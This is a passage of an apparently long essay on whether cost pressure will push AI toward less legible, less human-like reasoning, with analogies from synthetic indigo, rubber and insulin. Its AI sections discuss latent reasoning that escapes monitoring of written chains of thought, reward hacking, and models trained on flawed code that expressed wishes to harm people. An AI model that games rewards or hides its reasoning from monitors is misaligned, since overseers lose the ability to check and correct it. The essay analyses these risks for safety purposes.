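# Will Economic Pressure Make AI Less Human-Like, and What Would That Mean for Alignment?

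## What it means for AI to think like a human, and why alignment relies on it

Alignment is the work of making an AI system try to do what people would want it to do. Much of that work uses people as the standard. Developers train language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on text that people wrote. They read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works toward an answer, and they reward the answers that human judges prefer. Each practice relies on some resemblance between the system and a person. Developers may abandon that resemblance if a less human way of solving problems is cheaper or works better.

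This issue reached the news when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) described safety researchers' alarm over recurrent depth, a design in which a model passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes a word. Work done in those loops never appears as text. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but it is unclear whether the new design is the cause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told critics that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture, and Whizy Kim of the newsletter Tech Brew wrote that Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth only to a limited extent.

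### Three levels of likeness

An AI can resemble a human in its output (the results it gives), its behaviour (how it acts across situations) or its mechanism (how it works inside). People who disagree about whether AI "thinks like a human" often have different kinds of resemblance in mind.

The classic test of whether a machine's output is human-like is Alan Turing's. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then picked which one was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang, but only 36% of the time without that persona. The change of instructions roughly doubled the rate without changing the network itself. Interrogators also picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the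 time, so a short conversation evidently reveals little about what produced it.

Likeness of behaviour is a stricter standard, because it has to hold from one situation to the next. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained an open language model from Meta on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants left out of the training data better than specialised psychological models did in all but one experiment. It also predicted people's choices even when the story around a task changed. The training data included a decision task about spaceships hunting for treasure, and Centaur could predict what people did in a version about magic carpets. In a set of economic games, it predicted human players with 64% accuracy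 and an artificial player with only 35%, which suggests that it had learned something specific to people.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that the evidence does not show that Centaur works as a mind does. Its makers trained it to match human choices, so the match is unsurprising, and many different internal arrangements could produce the same choices. On the spaceship task, other language models came close to Centaur's accuracy with no training on the task, only a description of its structure to look up. Binz and colleagues had also reported that Centaur's internal activity matched human brain scans better after training, but Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues obtained high matches from models without that training. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, sees Centaur as a path towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition".

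*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) puts the same objection in cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's terms. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent only if they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture. Centaur is at most weakly equivalent to a person. Even that match breaks when someone rewords a task slightly in a way that changes its meaning for people but not for the model. This complicates claims about behaviour as well as mechanism, because a model behaves like people only over some range of situations, and that range may end just beyond the ones tested.

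Researchers have to look inside a model to study how it produces its answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traced how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. But when a user asks how it got the answer, Claude gives a human explanation that doesn't match this process, describing the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had to find its own way of doing them. The same research found that Claude plans rhymes in a way a human poet would recognise. Before it began the second line of a couplet, the network had already activated a rhyming word to end it, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". A single model can evidently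 be human-like in one operation and not in another. The method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so nobody can yet say which kind of operation is more common.

### How developers make a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers give a model the beginning of a document and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts the continuation a little better. They repeat this over an enormous amount of mostly human-written text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why this simple exercise teaches the model so much. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, the model needs a method of multiplication, and to continue a story in which a woman asks a secret rival for a job reference, it needs some representation of what both characters want. The paper compares the pretrained model to an author who can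 voice many characters.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) lists synthetic training data generated by other models alongside text from the public internet.

A pretrained model continues text, so developers train it further to make it helpful. They first show it examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to do whatever earned a high score. When the score is based on human feedback, people compare answers, and a separate program called the reward model learns to predict their preferences so that it can score far more answers than they could. Anthropic still has crowd workers choose between answers. In other cases, the score comes from an automatic checker, such as a software test or a proof checker, which rewards a correct result however the model reached it.

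*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that even the best models cannot solve a complex problem in a single step of computation. So the model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back as input and continues, much as a person works through a hard sum on paper. These notes are its written reasoning, or chain of thought. The alternative is latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps stay inside the model as numbers. Training is a large cost that a developer pays once per model, but the cost of use recurs with every question a customer asks, so a design that shortens the written notes can save money for as long as the product sells.

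### What each alignment approach needs

Alignment by imitation relies on AI behaving like a human. The hope is that a model trained on human writing will act as a decent person would, even in situations for which it saw no examples, so convincing output in familiar situations is not enough. The model doesn't strictly need to work internally like a human mind, as long as its behaviour stays human-like in new situations. Where it does, ordinary knowledge of people can help predict what the model will do. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend thinking about an assistant's training somewhat as parents think about a child's upbringing.

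Supervisors who rely on legible reasoning, meaning text that a person can read and correctly understand, need the model's mechanism to resemble a human's in only a limited way. The steps that decide the answer have to pass through the written words, and those words have to carry their usual meaning. The network may otherwise differ from a brain in every detail. Claude's explanation of how it adds fails this requirement, but the failure is harmless because the sum is small enough to do without written steps. On a long problem the model has to rely on written steps, which is a large part of why they are worth reading. It has to do so because its design limits how much it can work out without writing, and recurrent depth loosens that limit.

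Human feedback depends least on how the system works internally. People need only be able to judge the output, however the system produces it. But judges can be wrong, and a model may learn to produce answers that look right but aren't. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Judges also see only a sample of answers. For the rest, developers rely on the model to extend the judges' preferences as the judges would, so the method still depends on human-like behaviour.

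### The alignment tax

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the term as the extra money and developer time an aligned system requires compared with an unaligned alternative, plus any performance it loses. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the loss of all performance.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax. The performance tax is how much worse a model does at a task because it was aligned. The development tax is the cost of the researchers, computing and human raters needed to align it, and the time-to-deployment tax is the resulting delay before release. Leike proposed measuring the performance tax as the extra computing an aligned model needs, when used, to match the unaligned model. For example, if it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the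 tax is 100%.

Leike's own figures come from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback. He guessed that developing it had cost roughly 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The performance tax was negative for most purposes. On average, people in OpenAI's tests preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Customers will gladly pay for alignment when it makes a product better. Where it does not, Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, since customers can easily switch suppliers. Some companies accept the extra burden anyway. OpenAI, for example, monitors all of Astra's outside work that involves tools, which it says takes a significant amount of computing.

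A hypothetical developer expects to handle a billion tasks a year. Its legible system costs 10 cents a task to run, or $100 million a year. A second design scores equally well on every test but keeps most of its reasoning latent, and it costs 8 cents a task, or $80 million a year. The second design is 20% cheaper. Leike measures the extra cost relative to the cheaper system, so legibility carries a tax of 25%.

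Switching would save the developer $20 million, but without readable reasoning it would need $6 million of additional testing each year, and it expects the yearly chance of a serious failure to rise by ten percentage points. If such a failure would cost the company $50 million, the added risk has an expected cost of $5 million a year. The two costs then total $11 million, so the company switches. It would keep the legible system only if a failure cost it more than $140 million.

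Now suppose that a failure would do $300 million of damage, of which the company would bear $50 million and the public the rest. If we count everyone's losses, the cheaper design saves $20 million a year but costs $36 million a year in testing and risk. The company would still save money by choosing it, because the public would bear most of the damage.

Competition narrows the choice further. Suppose customers have been paying 12 cents per task, and a rival adopts the cheaper design and charges 10. The rival earns about a cent per task after testing and expected losses. The developer of the legible design earns nothing if it matches that price. It can keep its design if customers will pay two cents more for reasoning that someone can check, if a rule requires both firms to provide it, or if its engineers reduce the cost. The result depends on the assumed numbers, especially the cost of a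 failure, which real developers know least about.

### Convergence and divergence

The convergence hypothesis holds that AI thinks more like humans as it improves, while the divergence hypothesis holds that it thinks less like them. Either hypothesis needs to specify whether it concerns output or mechanism, because successive models could produce more human-like output while working in less human-like ways. Both hypotheses have serious advocates, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith found something plausible in each in a December 2025 talk.

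Rising accuracy alone doesn't show whether AI is becoming more or less human-like, because a correct answer looks the same whether or not the model reached it as a person would. Mistakes are more informative. Language models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mistake few numerate adults would make. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to limited ability. If they are right, stronger models should make fewer errors, and those errors should be more like people's. Persistent or new errors that no person would make would be evidence that AI is diverging from human thinking.

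For behaviour, the test is whether knowledge of people predicts what models do in unfamiliar situations. Marks and colleagues cite a finding that fits convergence well. Models trained to slip security flaws into code went on to express a wish to harm people, but models whose training requests openly asked for flawed code did not. The same distinction would matter in judging a human programmer. Conduct that resembles no person or character in the training text would be evidence for divergence, especially if it became more common as reinforcement learning took up a larger share of training. Marks and colleagues think that much more reinforcement learning could weaken models' resemblance to these people and characters. They had not noticed this happening during 2025, though they were reporting an impression and had not measured it.

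Mechanism is the hardest level to observe. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a definition from Google DeepMind to propose a way to estimate how much step-by-step work a model can do without writing it out. If this estimate rose steadily from one generation of models to the next, it would show a growing capacity for hidden reasoning, though models might not use all of it. If researchers found more of the concepts and procedures that people use inside stronger models, that would be evidence for convergence. Marks and colleagues qualify their own case by noting that current tools may most easily find the concepts a model carried over from human text, which would make the model look more familiar than it is.

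None of these observations would show that economic pressure was the cause. To show that, we need cases where producers could choose between a close copy of the original and a cheaper departure from it, and where the costs of both were recorded. AI companies publish few such figures, but many are available from the chemical industry.

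## Synthetic indigo: an exact copy that replaced the plant

Until the end of the nineteenth century, manufacturers made indigo, the blue dye of denim, from plant leaves. In 1897 the German chemical company BASF began selling indigo made from coal tar, and within twenty years synthetic indigo had taken most of the market. It contained the same blue molecule as the plant dye but lacked the other ingredients, and growers and dyers argued for years about whether those mattered.

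European planters in Bihar, in eastern India, were major suppliers of indigo, and their contracts obliged peasants to grow the crop for very little pay. The historian Prakash Kumar (2007) describes how the dye was extracted in *Plantation science*. Workers steeped the leaves in water, where the plant's enzymes broke down indican, the compound from which the dye forms. They then forced air through the greenish-yellow liquid until blue indigo sank to the bottom, boiled the indigo to clean it, dried it and cut it into cakes for export.

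Indigo does not dissolve in water, so a dyer first treats it with a reducing agent, a chemical that turns it into a soluble form. The yarn soaks this up, and air turns it back into solid blue indigo inside the yarn.

### The search for a cheap route

Indigo was an attractive product to copy because the world's plant indigo was worth an average of 80 million marks a year between 1880 and 1896, as much as the combined turnover of every coal-tar dye factory in Europe. The German chemist Adolf Baeyer began studying indigo in 1865. He found that its parent substance was a simpler compound called indole, but the only known source of indole was the indigo plant.

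Baeyer made indigo by other routes in 1878 and 1880, and BASF bought the rights to his work. The 1880 route started from toluene, a coal-tar chemical, and made a product that printers could apply to cloth and turn into indigo there. According to Meile der Innovationen, a German website on industrial inventions, BASF began making this product in April 1881 and gave up after three years. Kumar notes that it cost twice as much as plant indigo. BASF says a long delay followed because nobody could produce the raw materials cheaply in large volumes.

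Baeyer had made indigo before he fully understood its structure, which he worked out by 1883. Knowing the structure did not make the process any cheaper. Karl Heumann made the breakthrough in Zurich in 1890, when he found a way to make indigo from naphthalene, a cheap and abundant product of coal tar. The naphthalene first had to be turned into phthalic acid, and BASF learned from a broken thermometer that mercury was an excellent catalyst for this step.

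BASF launched "Indigo Pure BASF" in July 1897, and its German rival Hoechst soon followed. BASF's *Who we are* reports that development took 17 years and 18 million gold marks, more than the company's entire share capital at the time.

### How fast the plantations lost their market

John Lightfoot, of the Broad Oak printworks in England, recalled that his firm received its first cask of BASF indigo in August 1897, at a price of 19 pence. Plant indigo last appears in the firm's records in March 1900. By January 1907 a pound of synthetic paste cost 9 pence. If Lightfoot's price was also for a pound of paste, the price had more than halved in under ten years.

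The paste was only 20% indigotin, the chemists' name for the blue molecule, so its price per pound can't be compared directly with that of plant indigo. In Kumar's *Plantation Indigo and Synthetic Indigo* (2016), a London broker compares the paste with plant indigo that was 63% indigotin and sold for 36 pence a pound. A pound of indigotin therefore cost 45 pence in the paste and about 57 pence in the plant dye, 27% more. Kumar puts the average gap in the years before the First World War at 35%.

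British trade figures in Hansard (1911), the record of Parliament, allow a rough check. In 1906 Britain imported 39,042 hundredweight of synthetic indigo and 7,641 of natural, about five to one by weight. If the synthetic was all 20% paste and the natural averaged 60% indigotin, the ratio of actual dye was only 1.7 to one, and plants still supplied more than a third of the indigo dye that Britain imported nine years after BASF's launch. On the same assumptions, natural indigo cost between 18% and 44% more per unit of dye, depending on the year, which fits Kumar's average. Natural imports fell to 3,380 hundredweight in 1910. Synthetic imports also fell, to 28,196, probably in part because Hoechst had opened a factory in England in 1908.

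The decline was steeper in India. Exports from Calcutta, the main port for Bihar's indigo, fell within a decade to less than a fifth of their 1895–96 level. The official survey *Agriculture in India*, written around 1915, reports that the area under indigo had shrunk in twenty years from well over 1.25 million acres to 131,700. Some of that loss was due to an insect pest and a wilting disease, which from 1907 ravaged Java indigo, a high-yielding variety that planters had hoped would save them. But exports had already collapsed by then, so competition from synthetic indigo caused most of the decline.

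The planters charged 35% more than their synthetic competitor, so to match its price they would have needed about 35% more dye from the same crop at no extra cost. William Bloxam, a chemist at the University of Leeds, reported that indigo leaves held twice as much of the colour-giving compound as experts had believed. If so, the planters were wasting roughly half of it. Their association maintained that they already extracted at least 70% of the colour, and that expensive new methods would add 15% at best. Only Bloxam's estimate left room for plant indigo to compete. But he had no factory method for recovering the missing dye, and officials declined to renew his contract.

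### What the buyers tested for

Indigo buyers traditionally judged a cake by its colour, texture and weight. From the last quarter of the nineteenth century, they increasingly hired chemists to measure its indigotin content, and based the price on the result. A typical Bengal cake was about 60% indigotin. Under this test, sellers got no credit for the rest, which included a red dye called indirubin, along with brown matter, gluten, resins, minerals and water.

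BASF could therefore replace the plant dye by copying the one component that buyers tested for, and leave out everything else without lowering the price. One planter complained that calling synthetic indigotin "indigo" was like calling albumen an egg. The planters wanted buyers to judge a dye by how well it coloured cloth. Bloxam, who had studied the existing test's accuracy, called it "altogether useless and misleading", but a better measurement of indigotin would still have ignored the other ingredients.

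The planters arranged a trial at a textile mill in Cawnpore, in northern India, to show that those ingredients were useful. Around 1907 their scientist, Cyril Bergtheil, dyed matching pieces of serge, a woollen cloth, in two vats with equal amounts of indigotin, one containing plant indigo and the other BASF's. He reported that the plant indigo gave a considerably deeper and richer colour every time. The result is plausible, but Bergtheil worked for the planters and claimed a marked advantage only on wool. J. Grossman, a dye chemist in England, rejected his explanation and advised the planters to remove the brown matter and gluten.

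Dyers' own purchases are better evidence, and they varied by trade. Some wool dyers kept buying plant indigo for technical reasons. Others mixed a little of it into the synthetic dye to make the colour last better or to give it a coppery red tinge. Cotton printers were the largest group of customers, and most of them quickly switched because they preferred a pure dye without the plant's other ingredients. Even where those ingredients helped, a dyer at 1907 prices needed 27% more colour from each pound of indigotin to break even on plant indigo. The British government required natural indigo for naval uniforms until 1908, when it let the navy switch to the synthetic dye to save money.

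Synthetic indigo therefore shared the plant dye's mechanism where it mattered most, in dyeing. The same molecule coloured the cloth in the same way, so the output and behaviour were largely the same too. The match was less exact on wool, where the plant's other ingredients may have affected the shade. Dyers had no reason to care that the raw material and manufacturing process were completely different from the plantation's.

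By the First World War, the plant dye's supporters were trying to make it more like the synthetic one. The war had cut off German supplies, and in 1915 officials and planters met in Delhi to discuss a revival. Bernard Coventry, a former planter who now directed India's main agricultural research institute, told them that 90% of the world's dyers and printers had switched to synthetic indigo. He proposed selling plant indigo at a fixed strength, as synthetic indigo was. English dyers asked for a standardised paste instead of cakes that varied from batch to batch. The minister responsible for India said that natural indigo reached the market "in an unsuitable form", and that this was the main reason for new research (Hansard, 1916).

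### Why chemists copied this molecule

BASF could have sold a different blue dye, since chemists had already invented blues with new structures, including the alizarin blues and several azo dyes. Kumar writes that these largely failed to displace indigo because indigo's colour lasted better. An exact copy lasted just as well, and dyers already knew how to use the molecule. Copying had also worked before, when synthetic alizarin replaced the red dye from madder root.

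Indigo kept this advantage until BASF itself invented a better blue, the indanthrene dyes, which resisted both washing and light. These dyes have a different structure from indigo, and BASF says they increasingly replaced it.

Blue jeans revived indigo in the mid-1960s, partly because people like jeans that fade, though fading would once have counted against the dye. *Critical Review on Sustainability in Denim* expects synthetic indigo to drive the market because it produces high-contrast fading. A more durable dye would therefore be worse for jeans. *Chemoenzymatic indican for light-driven denim dyeing* (2024) calls indigo the only known molecule that gives denim its particular blue. The world can now make 70,000–80,000 tons of indigo a year, according to *Insights into the Regulation of Indigo Production in an Engineered Escherichia coli* (2026).

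### Attempts to make and use it differently

Current research mostly aims to keep the blue molecule and reduce the harm from making and applying it. Manufacturers now make indigo from aniline, which comes from benzene, and also use formaldehyde and hydrogen cyanide. Denim mills then need harsh reducing agents to dissolve the dye. The pollution reaches waterways and soil and can destroy crops, so some of the harm falls on people outside the industry. Charging more for a cleaner process is hard because the blue is the same and the wearer can't see any difference.

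One approach uses engineered bacteria to turn tryptophan, a common amino acid, into indole and then into indigo, which solves Baeyer's old problem of finding indole outside the indigo plant. *An overview of microbial indigo-forming enzymes* (Fabara and Fraaije, 2019) describes many natural and engineered enzymes that can make the dye. The difficulty is scale. *Biodegradation and Biotransformation of Indole* (2018) gives 920 milligrams per litre as the highest yield then reported from batch fermentation, in tanks of up to 3,000 litres. A full 3,000-litre tank at that concentration would contain less than three kilograms of indigo, so making 70,000 tons a year would take about 25 million batches. Newer strains may do better, but bacterial production is still far from that scale.

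Another approach uses indican, the soluble compound from the leaf. A mill can apply it to yarn and then split off the sugar that keeps it soluble, which forms indigo on the yarn without a reducing agent. *Chemoenzymatic indican* covers both the production and the dyeing, because a cleaner method also has to be affordable. *Antibiotic- and inducer-free biosynthesis of indican from crude glycerol* (2026) describes bacteria that make indican from a cheap raw material. According to its introduction, chemical synthesis still dominates industrial indigo production, so neither microbial indigo nor indican has yet taken much of the market.

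Other companies are trying to change the dyeing process. WTRLSS launched in August 2026 to sell a digital method of dyeing and finishing denim that should use much less water and energy, as Singsit (2026) reports in *WTRLSS set to redefine denim production with cleaner process*. It is too early to know whether mills will adopt it.

A more modest change is already on sale. The dye maker DyStar supplies mills with a 40% solution of indigo already converted to its soluble form, so they get the same blue without dissolving the powder themselves. In Textination's *DyStar Celebrates 125 Years of Indigo Excellence*, DyStar says the solution makes dyeing more efficient and stable, and safer for workers.

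## Synthetic rubber: a different material that took part of the market

Synthetic indigo had the same molecule as the plant dye it displaced. The synthetic rubber that American factories made in the 1940s had a different structure from natural rubber, cost more at first and worked badly in some products. It still took a large part of the market, and eighty years later synthetic and natural rubber each meet about half of world demand.

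### Two kinds of chain

Natural rubber comes from latex, a milky fluid in the bark of the tree *Hevea brasiliensis*. It consists of isoprene, a small molecule with five carbon atoms, joined end to end in very long chains. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for the US Senate, explains that these chains coil and tangle, which makes the material elastic. Raw rubber loses its shape under heat or pressure, so manufacturers vulcanise it, using sulphur to link neighbouring chains.

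Isoprene units can join in several ways. In the rubber tree, nearly all of them join in what chemists call the cis arrangement, so the chain is very regular. A French chemist turned pure isoprene into a rubbery solid in the nineteenth century, but chemists could not yet control the arrangement, and his method stayed in the laboratory.

Industry took up butadiene instead, a similar molecule with four carbon atoms, after the Russian chemist Lebedev found a cheap way to make it. The German company IG Farben combined butadiene with a second chemical, styrene, and sold the product as Buna S. American factories later made the same material under the code name GR-S, for "government rubber", using three parts butadiene to one part styrene, according to *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025). The two ingredients are arranged in no fixed order along the chain. Although its chains differ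 from those of natural rubber, styrene-butadiene rubber stretches for the same reason, and sulphur vulcanises it too.

### How war created the industry

Germany built its synthetic rubber industry before the United States did, because the Nazi government wanted to do without imports and began funding it in 1934. In 1938 Germany used 97,000 tons of natural rubber and 5,000 tons of synthetic. By 1943 it was using 4,000 tons of natural rubber and 90,000 tons of its own synthetic.

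Buna S made little progress in the United States, where buyers had a choice. IG Farben's American partner, Standard Oil of New Jersey, promoted it to tyre makers in 1938 and 1939. It cost more per pound than natural rubber, which sold for 20 cents or less, so Standard had to argue that tougher treads would justify the higher price. Officials knew that a war with Japan could cut off the supply of natural rubber. But Jesse Jones, who controlled the federal government's main lending agency, cancelled a planned synthetic rubber programme in February 1941 because he did not want to waste money on "expensive plants".

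A year later Japan took Singapore and then most of the region's plantations, and the United States lost 97% of its natural rubber supply. In January 1942 officials had set a target of 400,000 long tons of synthetic rubber a year (a long ton is slightly more than a tonne), and by April they had doubled it. President Roosevelt appointed a Rubber Survey Committee, whose recommendations included petrol rationing and a speed limit of 35 miles per hour, mainly to make existing tyres last.

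The government paid for 51 plants and hired private companies to run them. According to PSLC, a teaching website about polymers, GR-S output was 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945. The committee had asked for 450,000 tons in 1943, the year it considered critical, but the plants delivered about 40% of that. Plants that made butadiene from petroleum competed with aviation fuel production for equipment and raw materials. Simpler plants that used alcohol supplied more than four-fifths of the butadiene in 1943.

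Field estimates that the plants cost $700 million to build and about $1.46 billion to run for two years. They made three billion pounds of rubber during the war, at an average cost of 72 cents a pound, more than three times the pre-war price of natural rubber. This somewhat overstates the cost per pound, because the plants kept running after the war. Even so, Field calculates that the government could have bought and stored the same amount of natural rubber beforehand for $780 million. The government chose synthetic rubber because by 1942 it had no other source large enough.

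### The limits of the wartime material

GR-S was also harder to use than planners expected. Experts had told the committee that manufacturers would need to mix in at most 10% natural rubber. By the end of the war they needed about 30% overall, and large truck and aircraft tyres had to be made entirely of natural rubber. Blends took longer to mill and needed up to a third more labour. In 1944 synthetic rubber piled up in warehouses while the stock of natural rubber fell to 93,650 long tons. The War Production Board forecast that natural rubber would run out in 1946 if the United States had to invade Japan.

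Neoprene, an older speciality rubber, was similarly disappointing. In September 1942 the committee recommended making more of it because it appeared fully equivalent to natural rubber in combat tyres. By the following February, after further tests, the military had decided to use it in tyres only as a last resort.

These failures came from properties that mattered little in everyday products. A tyre flattens slightly where it meets the road and springs back as it turns. The rubber returns most of the energy used to bend it, and the rest becomes heat. Field notes that GR-S generates more of this heat than natural rubber. A car tyre is thin and lightly loaded, so the heat escapes. In a thick, heavily loaded tyre, the heat builds up and weakens the rubber until the tyre comes apart. GR-S therefore behaved like natural rubber in most driving, but not under the heaviest loads.

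### What governments did and what price did

In 1945, under official controls on how much natural rubber each product could contain, natural rubber made up only 13.2% of the rubber that American manufacturers used. Without such controls, they used about 40% natural rubber and 60% synthetic, and were reluctant to use less natural rubber, according to a 1956 government report quoted by Solo. The controls and the wartime shortage thus account for much of synthetic rubber's share in 1945, but manufacturers still used more synthetic than natural rubber when they could choose.

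Price helped keep it there. Time's *up crude up synthetic* reported soon after the war that the United States and three European governments had fixed the price of natural rubber from the Far East at 23.5 cents a pound, while American plants were making synthetic rubber for 18.5 cents on average. The government had already paid to build those plants and to learn how to run them. Natural rubber's price was also erratic, reaching a record 91 cents in 1950, according to Papers Past's *Rubber Consumption in U.S*.

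The law also required the use of synthetic rubber. President Truman told Congress that the Rubber Act of 1948 required the country to produce and consume a minimum quantity every year (The American Presidency Project, 1950), so the effects of this requirement and of price are hard to separate for this period. In a later message, he gave several reasons for the soaring demand for butyl, another synthetic (Truman Library, 1952). Natural rubber was expensive and its use was restricted, but manufacturers had also come to see that butyl was better for inner tubes.

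GR-S also improved. Chemists had known before the war that making it at a lower temperature gave a more flexible and harder-wearing product, but the wartime factories lacked refrigeration equipment. Phillips Petroleum developed the process after the war. Solo judged that this "cold rubber" could beat natural rubber in car treads even when natural rubber was substantially cheaper. Combined with better carbon black, a powder that strengthens rubber, it gave treads that lasted an estimated 10–30% longer. General Tire then found a way to blend in cheap oil, which cut raw material costs by perhaps 20%.

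Both companies did this work outside the government's research programme, which spent $50 million on synthetic rubber. Solo blames the programme's contracts, which paid companies the same fee whether or not they improved anything. General Tire developed the oil process with Polymer Corporation, which the Canadian government owned but required to make a profit. That suggests the incentive mattered more than ownership. The US government had created the American industry by paying a price no private buyer would have paid, and companies seeking a profit then improved the product enough to keep its customers.

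### The close copy that stayed small

In 1955, six months after the government sold its plants, Goodrich, Goodyear and Firestone each announced that it had made cis-polyisoprene, the molecule that makes up natural rubber, with the isoprene units joined almost entirely in the natural arrangement. Solo considered the problem of completely replacing natural rubber "solved".

This material closely resembled natural rubber but did not displace the rubber plantations as BASF's synthetic indigo had displaced the indigo plantations. Cost is probably a large part of the reason. A copy that performs no better than the original has to be cheaper to replace it. Rubber trees assemble the chain themselves, whereas a factory has to obtain pure isoprene and use special catalysts to control how the units join. Isoprene has generally cost more than butadiene, so the copy also struggled to compete with styrene-butadiene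 rubber, which had already taken the market for car treads. Solo foresaw something like this when he wrote that the new material might need public support "if commercial incentives are not sufficiently pressing". The copy arrived in peacetime, when manufacturers could buy natural rubber again and did not need a substitute.

The copy was also imperfect, because its chains are slightly less regular than the tree's and it lacks the traces of protein and fat found in natural rubber. Both the regularity and the traces seem to help natural rubber resist tearing. Indigo planters had made a similar case for the other ingredients in their dye, but most of their customers did not need those ingredients. Tyre makers have more reason to care about the difference, because their product might burst.

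Some manufacturers do treat natural rubber and synthetic isoprene rubber as interchangeable. Stroud (2026), in *Natural Rubber (TSR) Gains Nearly 7% in US Market*, attributes part of a price rise in May 2026 to tyre makers who switched from the synthetic to natural rubber because war had disrupted supplies of the synthetic. Stroud writes for a firm that sells price data, and one month's prices are weak evidence. But if the account is right, supplies of the synthetic can fail too, and some buyers then switch back to natural rubber.

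### Where natural rubber holds on

The International Rubber Study Group, an intergovernmental body, projected that the world would use 15.73 million tonnes of natural rubber (48%) and 16.77 million tonnes of synthetic rubber (52%) in 2025, according to European Rubber Journal's *IRSG expects significant growth in rubber demand to 2032* (2026). The group forecasts that natural rubber's share will be 49% in 2032.

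Total consumption in 2025 was 31.9 million tonnes, slightly less than projected. Macplas' *A market in pause* reports that use of natural rubber rose by 0.4% that year while use of synthetic rubber fell by 0.6%, so their shares hardly changed. Rubber World's *Global rubber consumption falls 5.3 percent in Q1* reports that in the first quarter of 2026, consumption of natural rubber was 6.3% lower than a year earlier and consumption of synthetic rubber was 4.3% lower. Even a full year at those rates would change the shares by only about half a percentage point.

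The products that depend on natural rubber are much the same as in 1945. USTMA's *Fast Facts Sustainable Natural Rubber* (2025), from the US tyre makers' association, says aircraft treads are almost entirely natural rubber because synthetic rubber "cannot perform in this application". Natural rubber is also the main component of heavy truck and bus treads. The association is campaigning for federal money to grow rubber in the United States, so it has an incentive to stress the need for natural rubber. But its members would have little reason to keep buying it for these tyres if a synthetic worked as well for less.

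MITRE's *Is Natural Rubber the Next Critical Material to Challenge the U.S. Economy?* (2024), written for the Department of Homeland Security, similarly concludes that some synthetics are better than natural rubber for certain purposes, but that none can replace it in every use and none is a good candidate for aircraft and heavy equipment tyres. Field, discussing that report, gives heat build-up as the key reason. The American government has wanted a complete substitute since 1942, and the plantations are still concentrated in Southeast Asia, so a lack of motive to replace natural rubber cannot explain why these tyres still use it.

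Rubber buyers could choose different materials for different uses. A car tread needs to wear slowly at a low price, and synthetic rubber, with a different chain structure, could do that as well as natural rubber or better. An aircraft tyre has to stay cool and strong under a heavy load, so manufacturers kept using natural rubber for it. A substitute's market share therefore depends on how much of the demand comes from uses that need a property it lacks. For rubber, that demand has been large enough to keep the plantations in business.

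MITRE recommends a national stockpile, the measure Jones had neglected, and more research into synthetic rubber and other rubber-producing plants. USTMA supports work on two such plants, a desert shrub called guayule and a species of dandelion, and both have yielded successful experimental tyres. Guayule supplied almost a fifth of the rubber in American goods in 1910, before revolution in Mexico disrupted the harvest. Both plants make the same cis-polyisoprene chain as the rubber tree, so their rubber could be used in the heavy tyres in which styrene-butadiene rubber overheats.

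## Insulin: a copy that was later altered to work better

Insulin makers first tried to copy a natural molecule exactly, as BASF had done with indigo. They succeeded by 1982, and by 1996 they were selling analogues, versions whose structure they had deliberately changed. When injected, analogues mimic a healthy pancreas more closely than the natural hormone does. They also sold at much higher prices, so better performance may not be the only reason they took over.

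Insulin lowers blood sugar. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none and need injections to survive. In type 2 diabetes, which is far more common, the body responds poorly to its own insulin, and many patients eventually need injections too. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, a fall in blood sugar that can make a person lose consciousness.

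### From animal glands to bacteria

On 11 January 1922, doctors in Toronto injected an extract of animal pancreas into Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old with diabetes. It barely lowered his blood sugar. The biochemist James Collip purified the extract, and a second injection twelve days later worked. For the next sixty years, manufacturers extracted insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle.

Human insulin consists of 51 amino acids in two linked chains. Pig insulin differs from it by one amino acid and cattle insulin by three. *Impact of structure and formulation changes on the function of insulin products* (Yang, Shahinozzaman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25–30% of patients developed antibodies to cattle insulin, 10–15% to pig insulin and fewer than 5% to human insulin. *One-hundred year evolution of prandial insulin preparations* (Bolli, Porcellati and colleagues, 2021) attributes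 the antibodies mainly to impurities, which manufacturers had almost eliminated from animal insulin during the 1970s. If so, the lower antibody rate is a weaker reason to copy the human molecule than it seems.

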